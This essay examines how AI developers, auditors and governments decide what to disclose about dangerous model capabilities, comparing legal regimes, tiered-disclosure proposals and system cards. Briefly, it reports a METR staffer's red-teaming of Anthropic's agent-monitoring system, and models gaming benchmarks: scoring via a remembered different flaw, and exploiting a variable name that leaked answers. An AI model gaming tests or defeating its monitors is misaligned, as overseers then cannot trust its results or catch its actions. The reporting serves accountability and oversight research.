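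The report revealed part of a closely guarded secret but left out a good deal. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, meant to keep the rest secret. In a foreword reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, he warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

The report is a weaker precedent than its preface suggests. Readers learned about the bomb after their government had used it twice, so they could debate what to do next but had no say in the original decision. The explosions had also already shown the world that such a bomb worked. An AI developer gives away more when it announces a capability that nobody has seen in use, because the announcement confirms that the capability exists.

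### What AI researchers asked for and what they got

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that as long as governments weren't overseeing these companies effectively, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets.

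That October, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo went further in an article for TIME. Ball was a policy researcher who later advised the White House on AI, and Kokotajlo was a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the letter. They wanted companies to tell the public when they first observed a major new capability, even in a model still in development. They also wanted companies to protect whistleblowers and to publish both the goals and rules they train models to follow and their reasons for thinking the models safe. They argued that careful regulation is impossible if the public and even many experts "have no idea what is being built", as quoted in Transformer.

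In 2025 companies didn't reliably publish test results even when they released a model. Transformer reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. For weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested its model for dangerous capabilities.

Legislators then enacted part of the programme. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, and it protects whistleblowers. For models still in internal use only, however, developers send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state's emergency services office. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so much of the early warning stays confidential.

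Anthropic came closer to what Ball and Kokotajlo had asked for when it described Mythos Preview in April 2026 without putting the model on general sale. But its staff had started using an early version six weeks before, and the company chose the announcement date itself. Developers still largely don't meet Peter Wildeford's demand for disclosure soon after discovery. This may be partly because a developer often doesn't know what it has found until it has run more tests, and an early announcement could easily be wrong.

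### Whether the public can judge a technical finding

Most people can't evaluate a virology test or a simulated cyberattack, but experts can explain the results to them. In 1945, Smyth didn't expect the average citizen to understand how an atomic bomb worked, so he wrote for scientists and engineers who could explain it to everyone else.

Publishing AI findings lets outsiders check them. The publication Transformer describes an independent analysis of the biological tests that OpenAI ran on o1-preview, one of its 2024 models. The analyst couldn't tell from the tests whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Voters can see why that matters without understanding the tests. The analyst could raise the problem only because OpenAI had published its results.

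Publication may also change behaviour when hardly anyone reads the documents. Bovens notes that school inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain put their reports online. He found little evidence that many parents acted on them, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* similarly argues that citizens need a right to information if elections are to work as oversight, and that whether they use it is a separate question.

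Many of the decisions that follow a finding aren't technical. Specialists can estimate how much a model helps an attacker, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept or who should pay for the defences. The objection that the public lacks the expertise to judge findings is stronger when specialists disagree, because voters then have to decide whom to trust, and some will dismiss the warning as advertising.

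### What need not be published

Developers could announce that a capability exists, how strong it is and roughly where it works. Supporters of public announcements don't need them to publish how testers elicited it, and an announcement about biology wouldn't name a pathogen or describe a procedure. Wildeford told Transformer that he wants the information needed "to evaluate whether companies are telling the truth". For many readers, that means test scores, comparisons with human experts and a fair account of the tests' limits.

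Without the method, an outside scientist can look for weaknesses in a test but can't repeat it, so the public still has to take some of the finding on trust. The companies now "both do the homework and grade the homework", in Wildeford's words, so Transformer suggests third-party audits as one way to reduce the need for that trust.

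## The case for telling different audiences different amounts

Auditors, regulators and software maintainers who have signed a confidentiality agreement can read things that a company would never publish. Supporters of tiered disclosure would therefore tell everyone the basic facts of a finding and give the details only to people who need them.

Tiered disclosure involves a separate decision about each layer of a finding, so it is more than a halfway point between silence and announcement. A hospital manager needs to know that attacks on neglected software are about to get cheaper, but has no use for the prompts behind the test result. An auditor needs the prompts, or at least a good account of them. If the two get different documents, an attacker who reads only the hospital's version learns much less. But the attacker still learns that the capability exists, so tiered disclosure doesn't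 reduce the hazard of spreading the idea itself.

### A clearing house for findings

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* still has the most detailed design. The design is meant to keep information confidential, but it also sets out how to sort information by audience, which any tiered scheme has to do.

The process starts with a finder, who may be a company employee, a contracted tester, a government tester or an independent researcher. The finder reports to the developer and a coordinator, ideally an office in the US government. The coordinator should collect only what it needs to route the report, because an office that held the full details of every dangerous finding would be an obvious target for spies.

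The coordinator then decides how urgent the report is. CISA already does this for software flaws, sorting them into categories such as "track", "attend" and "act" based on how easily someone could automate an attack and how badly it might harm the public. The proposal would adapt that system to AI capabilities. According to the proposal, one official might take a label such as "high" to mean 10 expected deaths and another 1,000. Everyone using the labels would need to agree on at least the rough order of magnitude.

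Next, the coordinator sends the report to a working group for that type of risk, led by an agency that knows the subject. If hundreds or thousands of people could die, the response moves up to the President and the National Security Council. Outside government, only defenders who can act on the finding hear about it.

In one of the proposal's two worked examples, academic researchers test an AI biological design tool before its release and find that it produces plausible dangerous viruses more often than earlier versions did. They tell the company, which has to tell the coordinator. If the company doesn't, the researchers can do so themselves as whistleblowers. A military laboratory checks the result, health agencies plan countermeasures, and synthesis firms work on better screening. The defenders have roughly 6 to 12 months before many others could build a similar tool.

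The office would be small. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a shorter version written for Congress, Kraprayoon, O’Brien and Ee (2024) budgeted $8 million a year for 15 staff and their systems to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. They expected most reports to come from the 5 to 10 companies building the most advanced models.

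They also thought a trusted channel would prevent some careless publication. A researcher who has found something alarming and has nobody to tell may post it online. This is a good argument for the scheme, even for people who want more openness than it provides.

The proposal's weakness is that none of its seven recommendations sets a date for telling the public or makes anyone responsible for doing so. Defenders could always benefit from another month, so the finding could stay confidential until it leaks or a rival releases something similar.

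### Rivals, independent experts and the public

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses less on the office and more on who receives what. Under its framework, only government learns how a developer builds its models, including the training data, the computing power and the plans for upcoming training runs. Government, other developers and selected independent experts all receive test results, reports of incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and an account of the developer's safeguards.

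How much a developer tells each audience depends mostly on commercial sensitivity. In the cybersecurity examples given by Kolt and colleagues, a developer tells only government where its data centres are, but also tells rivals and outside experts if its model can find and exploit software flaws. They reason that rivals can use the warning to check their own models, while training methods would mostly help them compete. Someone worried mainly about attackers might expect the reverse arrangement. The paper does, however, let a developer restrict the most dangerous findings to certain agencies, and it expects the outside experts to keep information very secure. Kevin Esvelt, who argues for secrecy about dangerous viruses, co-wrote the paper, so the two views are evidently compatible.

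A developer would receive other companies' information only if it contributed its own, a rule meant to stop free riding. Companies could also pay a deposit on joining and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. Reports that might embarrass a company could go to rivals and experts without its name, while government would get the named version. The paper concedes that readers may be able to guess the company from the tests it ran, which seems quite likely with so few leading developers.

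Neither 2024 proposal includes the public among its recipients. Voters would see only what companies chose to publish anyway, so neither proposal gives them the basic facts they would get under the full tiered position.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that companies use for their own research and engineering, often before anyone outside can try them. It argues that developers should disclose, among other things, whether an internal model is far ahead of the public ones in areas such as cyberattacks. The public would get a summary, and regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details.

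Besides cutting passages out, a developer can tell regulators first and the public a little later, as the paper suggests for information about how internal models relate to released ones. It can also publish a proportion instead of an amount, such as the share of its computing power that goes to internal models. Readers can then see a sudden jump without learning how many chips the company has.

Some experts support tiered disclosure, though there is not much agreement on how to divide the tiers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate AI risks, with a focus on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Participants favoured sharing general conclusions widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies, with access depending on each recipient's security clearance and legal role.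 They also wanted legal protection for anyone who discloses a risk in good faith before a fix exists, because without it the safest course for that person is to say nothing.

The workshop's advice on structure is harder to apply. Participants thought that outsiders might learn more from how a risk model fits together than from its numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to reuse. But they also thought that only trusted bodies should see some of the structure. These specialists found tiered disclosure reasonable, but hardly anyone has tried it, so their opinions don't show whether it works.

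### What became of the 2024 proposals

The clearing house depended heavily on President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report test results to the Commerce Department. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn those requirements, and asked Congress to write them into law. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

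Hersman's call for a new channel suggests that nothing had filled the gap by 2026, at least in biology. The US government took up AI security again in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, and in October the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued practices for handling AI incidents.

Kolt and colleagues' framework hasn't become an institution either, but lawmakers in California, New York and Europe have adopted arrangements that resemble parts of it. Under all three, companies give governments information that the public doesn't see. None makes a developer's access to information about its rivals depend on what it shares.

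### Who sees what under the law

| Rules | What anyone can read | What officials receive in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer's safety framework; a report with each new model, including a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments; from 2027, a yearly anonymised report on incidents | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months; reports of critical safety incidents |
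| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The developer's safety framework; yearly reports from a new state office | Periodic private reports; notice of safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries of the developer's framework and model report, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full model report |

Suppose a company in California discovers that its unreleased model can break into power grids. The company doesn't have to publish a model report until it releases the model. A worrying test result generally isn't a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt and the model stayed under control. The finding should appear in the confidential summary for the state's Office of Emergency Services, but that summary is exempt from records requests. The yearly anonymised report covers incidents but not these summaries.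 If the company never releases the model, the public may never hear about the finding.

The law puts some limits on redaction. A developer may cut material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the cut. Each cut is therefore a shallow secret, meaning that the public knows something was withheld but not its contents. The developer must keep the full version for five years, but the state doesn't automatically receive it.

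The European rules are stronger on this point. A company that signs the Code must send its full model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, and may withhold only what national security law requires, so at least one outside body can compare the public summary with the full report. The public sees less, because signatories must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive material from it. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance with the EU's AI Act in another way.

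New York's law is similar to California's, partly because the governor negotiated amendments to align them. The main practical difference is that New York allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

Neither American law requires the state to pass a finding on to the software maintainers, grid operators or synthesis firms that could act on it. The clearing house would have done this, and the lack of one is a big gap, because a confidential summary held by an emergency office helps nobody unless someone there knows whom to call.

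### Who controls the redactions

Under nearly all these arrangements, the developer writes the public version. It can keep a reassuring test, drop an embarrassing one and cite security as the reason. Readers can't tell whether the developer made a cut to protect the public or its share price. Tiering may make this worse, since people trust a selective account more when they know that officials have received a longer one.

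In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed to giving outside evaluators lasting access to the company, with desks, laptops and the same permissions as internal risk staff. As part of that commitment, he proposed a rule that a developer may remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

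The rule would stop a company from deleting a finding that is merely unfavourable. It is less useful when a finding is both unfavourable and sensitive, as many findings about dangerous capabilities are. If evaluators discover that a model will help with cyberattacks despite its safeguards, the finding is useful to attackers, bad for the company's reputation and probably bad for sales. "Commercially sensitive" could cover almost anything a customer would dislike, so someone other than the developer needs to judge whether a deletion is justified.

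Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, examine how outside evaluators might do that. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company with access to its systems, staff and documents. The idea is common elsewhere, and the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. The paper is mainly about how companies control the AI systems they use themselves, not about hacking or weapons tests, but it faces the same choice about what to tell the public. It describes four options:

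- The public learns nothing, not even that a review took place.
- The evaluators announce the review, its purpose and its dates, but no findings.
- They publish a summary of their findings, their access and the limits of their work.
- They publish a detailed report with methods, evidence and unresolved questions.

An announcement without findings may mislead people, who could assume the company passed. A summary gives readers the evaluators' conclusions but doesn't let them check the evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. Under their proposal, developers would have a narrow right to redact, evaluators would have the final say over the text, and each report would state whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

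The paper also considers an exit clause, which would let the developer block the findings as long as the review's purpose and dates were published. Companies might be more willing to let evaluators in on those terms. But if ten companies host reviews and three block bad results, the seven published reports will make the industry look safer than it is. Because the dates are public, readers can at least count the three missing reports and draw their own conclusions. The paper favors a guarantee that developers can't block publication.

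### An outside reader of the full text

One way to address redaction is to have an outsider read the unredacted document and tell the public whether the cuts are fair. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, has come closest to doing this. For a report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic shared existing internal materials with METR and answered METR's written and spoken questions. This is much more than an ordinary reader gets, and it lets a reviewer compare the company's claims with its records.

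METR went further in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. He found several previously unknown weaknesses, and METR thought some of them would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of the company's systems. Anthropic fixed one in less than 24 hours. A reviewer with only a finished report would probably have missed these weaknesses, because Anthropic didn't know about them and couldn't have included them.

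The review at OpenAI that summer is a harder test, because it followed a public embarrassment. METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, spent six days there investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI agreed to more visits so they could address gaps in earlier drafts. Even so, they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to give a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

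METR's report explains how significant the redactions were, as an outside reviewer should. But the terms allowed OpenAI to remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms, which falls well short of Amodei's rule. If OpenAI had removed the central finding, METR could have told readers that the redactions were serious, but apparently not what had been removed.

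Another METR publication, the *Frontier Risk Report*, has a different weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information for the report and let METR publish it without their approval. But METR noted that some supporting context had been removed and that not every omission was marked. Readers therefore can't tell where all the gaps are, and have to trust METR's judgement that the rest isn't misleading.

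This suggests that an outside reader is a real check only if they see the whole text, mark where it was cut, and are free to publish a disagreement. Independence also matters. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that no organisation should provide services to a developer and later audit it. That standard is hard to meet in a field with so few qualified evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods before evaluators can take jobs at companies they have reviewed, and a ban on payments that depend on the result.

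An evaluator who thinks a company is hiding something serious also needs someone to report it to. The paper proposes that evaluators first approach a senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases a government agency, which would receive a largely unredacted report. The evaluator could then move a finding from one tier of disclosure to another when the developer refused to. Companies may be reluctant to accept reports to a government agency while the arrangement is voluntary.

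### Committing to a document without revealing it

A developer can also use a hash function to make it impossible to rewrite a secret document later without anyone noticing. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called its hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown document from its hash, or to write two different documents with the same hash.

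Suppose a developer finishes a test report on 1 March and thinks it is too dangerous to publish. It posts the report's hash on its website that day. When it publishes the report on 1 September, anyone can run the same function on the file and compare the result with the hash from March. A match shows that this is the document the developer had in March, because softening one sentence or moving one comma would change the hash.

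The developer should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a short document. If the document says only "the model reached the threshold" or "the model did not reach the threshold", anyone can hash both sentences and see which one matches. The random string creates far too many possibilities to try, and the developer reveals it along with the document.

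Anthropic's hashes for unpatched flaws in April 2026 were commitments of this kind. The method suits software flaws well because each one can be revealed when its fix is released. A capability never gets a fix, so a developer would have to choose another trigger in advance, such as a fixed date or the general release of a comparable model. Otherwise it could keep the document secret forever and still claim to have made a commitment.

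If a regulator and an auditor each receive what the developer calls the full report, they can also check their copies against the public hash to confirm that they have the same text, without showing it to each other. A developer could hash each redacted passage separately, with its own random string, and reveal each one when it stops being dangerous. Readers could eventually judge whether each cut had been reasonable.

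A matching hash doesn't show that the document is true. If a company ran a weak test in March and published the report in September, the report would be authentic but the test would still be weak. The company could also write two reports with opposite conclusions, post both hashes and later publish only the convenient report. To prevent this, it would have to label each hash and promise to publish every report. Even then, a hash can't show that the company wrote down everything it knew or had a good reason to keep the document secret in the meantime. Someone outside the company would still have to read the document before it is published to check those things.

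## How system cards and official test reports choose between detail and vagueness

Few outsiders see a developer's full findings, so most people depend on what developers and government testers decide to publish. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published several documents about a single dangerous model, some much more detailed than others.

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. On the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave security specialists a fuller account of the model's hacking.

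OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in stages. On 7 August, it warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the higher of the two levels in its risk policy. OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before, so the warning was very close to the prompt disclosure Peter Wildeford had asked for. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the level and summarised the evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later with a short summary, *Safety overview* (2026), and a full report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

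| Document | Existence | Strength | Tasks | Elicitation | What is missing, and the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos system card | Hacking: yes. Help with known biological or chemical weapons: uncertain | Scores beside earlier models, expert grades, trial results | Named hacking tests; biology by type of work | Tools, time limits, group sizes | Details of a research advance, as "research-sensitive"; some old tests, as uninformative |
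| Carlini and colleagues | Hacking: yes | Counts of working attacks and serious crashes | Named software where a fix exists | The general setup and its cost | Details of over 99% of the flaws, because they have no fix |
| OpenAI, *Path to Astra* | Hacking: Critical | One perfect score and comparisons with the previous model | A browser and an operating system, both unnamed | Very little | More detail, promised for the system card |
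| OpenAI, safety overview | Hacking: Critical | No hacking scores | "Many well-protected systems" | Nothing about the hacking tests | Biology, with no reason given |
| OpenAI, Astra system card | Hacking: Critical. Biology and chemistry: High, as a precaution | Scores, human comparisons, outside tests | Types of target | Hours, tools, number of agents | Product names and attack details, because fixes may be missing; biological scenarios, as information hazards |

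### What the short versions leave out

Someone who read only the safety overview would think Astra's dangerous capabilities all involved hacking, and could not judge whether the model deserved the Critical label.

A model reaches OpenAI's threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Hardened systems have extra defences against intruders.

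On 1 September OpenAI reported that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system using previously unknown flaws. The OpenAI system card repeats this and adds that Astra's first success against the browser took 29 hours. Experts later found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked it to try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

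Irregular, an outside testing firm, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

This is strong evidence that Astra is much better at hacking than the previous model, but weaker evidence that it can break into "many" hardened critical systems, since OpenAI's own experts describe two targets and the outside testers found none. OpenAI may still have been right to apply the label, because tests tend to underestimate a model and it is safer to apply strong safeguards too early than too late. Only readers of the full card have the details needed to debate whether the label was justified.

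The card also changes how to interpret Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. *Path to Astra* mentioned a concern that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one example from the card, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but still received full marks because it remembered a different flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test using flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor.

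Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. According to its system card, Anthropic made this into a standard test with 250 trials. The test used only part of the browser and left out some of its main defences, and nearly every successful run relied on the same two flaws, both since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. The large number of successes therefore shows that the model exploits flaws reliably, but not that it found 181 separate flaws.

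In these cases, the shorter accounts made the models sound more dangerous than the full ones did, even though people who prefer vague announcements often see them as the cautious choice. This happened because the limits of a test are among the first details people cut when they write a summary.

A capability label without figures can also mislead attackers about what they would get. OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability with some safeguards loosened. In the system card, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration attack when ordinary safeguards were on, and 92% with the access given to vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. An attacker who reads these figures learns that the public version is a poor tool, but also that a defender's account would be worth stealing.

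### What a "High" rating in biology means

OpenAI's other label for Astra, High in biology and chemistry, is less certain than it first appears. The level concerns whether a model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. Near the start of the card's section on severe risks, OpenAI states that Astra "reaches" this level. A few paragraphs later, it explains that it is treating the model as High as a precaution and that laboratory studies might change the conclusion. It also treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution in July 2025.

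The precaution rests partly on four tests of whether a model can solve practical laboratory problems. OpenAI compared each score with a level it considers a warning sign, usually the score of an expert who does better than about 80% of other experts. Three of the four scores were above that level. But Astra refused to answer many questions, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, reasoning that a model may know something it won't say.

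| Test | Warning level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Without that adjustment, only two of the four results are above the warning level. OpenAI's method is reasonable for a company that wants to avoid underestimating a risk, but it means that training a model to refuse more questions can raise its danger score even if it has learned no biology. OpenAI points this out, and attributes most of the very large jumps in some scores to safety training. It also thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful.

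SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra independently, instead scored the model only on the questions it did not refuse. On a virology test, Astra answered 57.8% of these correctly, the highest score SecureBio had seen.

OpenAI ran four biological design tests for the Critical level in biology, which covers helping experts create new threats, and Astra scored below the warning level on all four. The company based three of these warning levels partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and calls them preliminary. The result is reassuring, but a different group of experts might have set the levels lower.

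Anthropic also states what result it would consider notable on each of its biology tests. These levels help explain why it found it so hard to judge whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. According to the Anthropic card, a median expert grade of 2 out of 4 would be a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability, and the model received exactly 2. It scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks where the notable level was 0.80. Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79 on the first task, so only 0.02 separated the model that missed the level from the one that passed it. On a set of virology questions with images, Mythos Preview scored 0.574, well above the expert average of 0.221. But it didn't reach the notable level in the trial where biologists wrote protocols, or on a test of getting round DNA-order screening.

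By September 2026 Anthropic was more certain about a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, which it judged to have reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Researchers proposed the STREAM reporting standard in 2025 to make this kind of checking possible for every card. It starts with chemical and biological tests. Under it, developers would report what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. Hardly any of this information is hazardous to publish. A developer can give the number of questions, the scoring rule, the human scores and the effort it put into getting the best from the model without printing any questions. A sample question is the hardest item to publish because a realistic one might help an attacker. But even without one, readers of OpenAI's figures for Astra can recalculate the result, object to how OpenAI treated refusals and ask why it relied on tests it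 was thinking of retiring.

### Whether hacking gets more detail than biology

Biology takes up roughly twice as many pages as hacking in the Mythos Preview card. However, much of the hacking evidence is in the technical post, and coverage of the two subjects differs more in the kind of detail than in the amount.

Developers give far more detail about hacking tasks than about biological ones. Carlini and colleagues explain the old OpenBSD flaw almost line by line because it has a fix. For an unfixed flaw in software that keeps customers separate on shared cloud servers, they give only the type of program, the kind of damage, and a hash of the full account. They can publish the rest once a fix exists. Biology has no equivalent fix that would allow the details to be published later, and neither company's card gives comparable detail about a biological plan.

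The clearest comparison is in the OpenAI card, because one company made both choices in the same document. OpenAI lists the catastrophic hacking scenarios it worries about:

- an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system
- disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure
- a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

It also developed three biological scenarios, each with a different pathogen and a different kind of attacker. It keeps these private because they may be information hazards, and has shared them only with selected outside parties for feedback.

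That difference seems justified, because a criminal gains little from hearing that banks and power stations are targets. A list of pathogens that experts consider plausible weapons would be much more useful to someone planning an attack, and it would stay useful for years.

Elicitation follows the same pattern. Carlini and colleagues describe their general setup, the gist of the request they gave the model and the cost of the runs. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the main one. Defenders need such figures to estimate how soon ordinary criminals could afford to do the same, but criminals can read them too.

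Biology gets better evidence, though, on how much a model helps people who lack expertise. Policymakers want to know this because it affects how many attackers there could be. The Anthropic card gives part of the answer in its protocol-writing trial. The participants were PhD-level biologists without weapons experience, so the trial did not measure help to beginners. Those using Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. Anthropic also had the model do the task alone five times. Those attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the 4.3 averaged by people using the model, so the people apparently added little.

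For hacking, Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a complete, working attack. The post omits how many engineers tried this and how often it failed, so readers can't tell whether it works nine times in ten or once in fifty. Publishing the success rate would help attackers little more than the anecdote already does, so security hardly explains the omission.

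### The reasons developers give for omissions

Both companies mostly cite security when they leave something out. The OpenAI card doesn't name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, to protect systems that may still lack a fix. It only summarizes an internal report on Astra's safeguards, because the full report contains information that attackers might use. These reasons are specific enough for a reader to assess, and the first will no longer apply once the systems are fixed.

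Anthropic gives a vaguer reason for its most important omission. Besides weapons and hacking, the company watches for signs that AI is speeding up AI research, because faster progress could become difficult to control. It combines many test results into a single index of capability. With Mythos Preview, that index was rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the old trend from the new one. In the system card, Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human researchers, mainly because those researchers said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly.

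Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it is least able to support in public, because the details are "research-sensitive". That term could refer to a trade secret or to knowledge that would help anyone build a more dangerous model. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more information, but ordinary readers have to take its word on a question where it has a clear interest in the answer.

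The card gives no reason for some omissions. It describes hacking tests by "external partners" without naming them, although elsewhere it names METR and Epoch AI as testers. Readers therefore can't ask those partners about the tests.

Developers also drop tests that are no longer informative. Anthropic left out biology tests on which Claude Opus 4.5 had already done as well as the tests could measure, and another because it had found problems with the tasks and scoring. OpenAI did better by reporting two biology tests one last time as it retired them and explaining what was wrong with them. In one, a variable name revealed how many of the options were correct, and some early versions of the model had detected this. The disclosure is embarrassing, but it helps readers judge how much to trust that test's results in earlier cards.

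Neither company cites commercial harm as plainly as it cites security. This may be because few omissions are made for commercial reasons, or because security is a much easier reason to give in public. Readers can't tell which when the company decides both what to omit and how to explain it.

### Late and missing cards

Readers can learn even from a vague system card that someone ran the tests. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out without a card in 2025, outsiders couldn't be sure of that. A card might be missing because the developer ran no tests, disliked the results or had not finished the paperwork.

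OpenAI had improved a good deal by the time of Astra. It gave a warning almost four weeks before release and published a full card on the day. It has also kept a dated list of changes to the card. On 9 September it qualified its claims about how well Astra's good behaviour in tests would carry over to other settings, and on 22 September it corrected some health scores. Without such a list, a company could soften a finding after journalists had moved on, and nobody would notice. OpenAI's safety overview, which many more people are likely to read, omits the main caveat that OpenAI added to the matching summary in the card.

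Developers can also publish reports on models they have not released, as Anthropic did with a risk report in August 2026.

### Tests by government bodies

Governments face the same choice when they test models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, published its own results on Mythos Preview in April 2026, naming the model and reporting its success rate. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version tested in May completed it in 6 of 10.

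Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and success at one didn't affect the next, a model that succeeded at each step about 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attacks, while one that succeeded 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains why a model can go quite quickly from rarely finishing an attack to usually finishing one.

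The counts also let readers see how uncertain the improvement is. With only ten attempts each, two equally capable versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so AISI's figures could reflect a big improvement or luck. Readers could not have worked this out if AISI had announced only that the new version was "twice as successful".

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, chose much less detail. On 18 November 2026 it published the results of covert tests on four chatbots, reporting that the harmful plans it obtained were largely viable. It withheld the prompts and did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan. It had also run too few trials for statistical analysis.

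Withholding the prompts is easy to defend, because readers could have used them to get the same plans. Withholding which model produced which plan is harder to judge. Publishing that information would have shown would-be attackers which chatbot to use. But accountability, as Mark Bovens defines it, requires a particular actor who has to explain its conduct. Without that information, each of the four companies can suppose that the worst results belonged to one of the others, and customers can't tell which product is riskiest and avoid it.

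GAO could have reduced this problem by giving the full results to the four companies and the relevant committees in confidence, and saying publicly that it had done so. It could also have published more about its method, including how many attempts it made, how many failed and who judged the plans. These details wouldn't help an attacker much, and without them "largely viable" could mean almost anything from a sound plan to a plausible essay.

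### The charge that danger is advertising

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also implies that it is very powerful, and some people suspect that companies make the claim for that reason. OpenAI faced this accusation in 2019, when it held back its language model GPT-2. Two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) described the model as "supposedly" so good that Anthropic had decided not to make it generally available, then moved on with the words "Whatever the truth of this claim".

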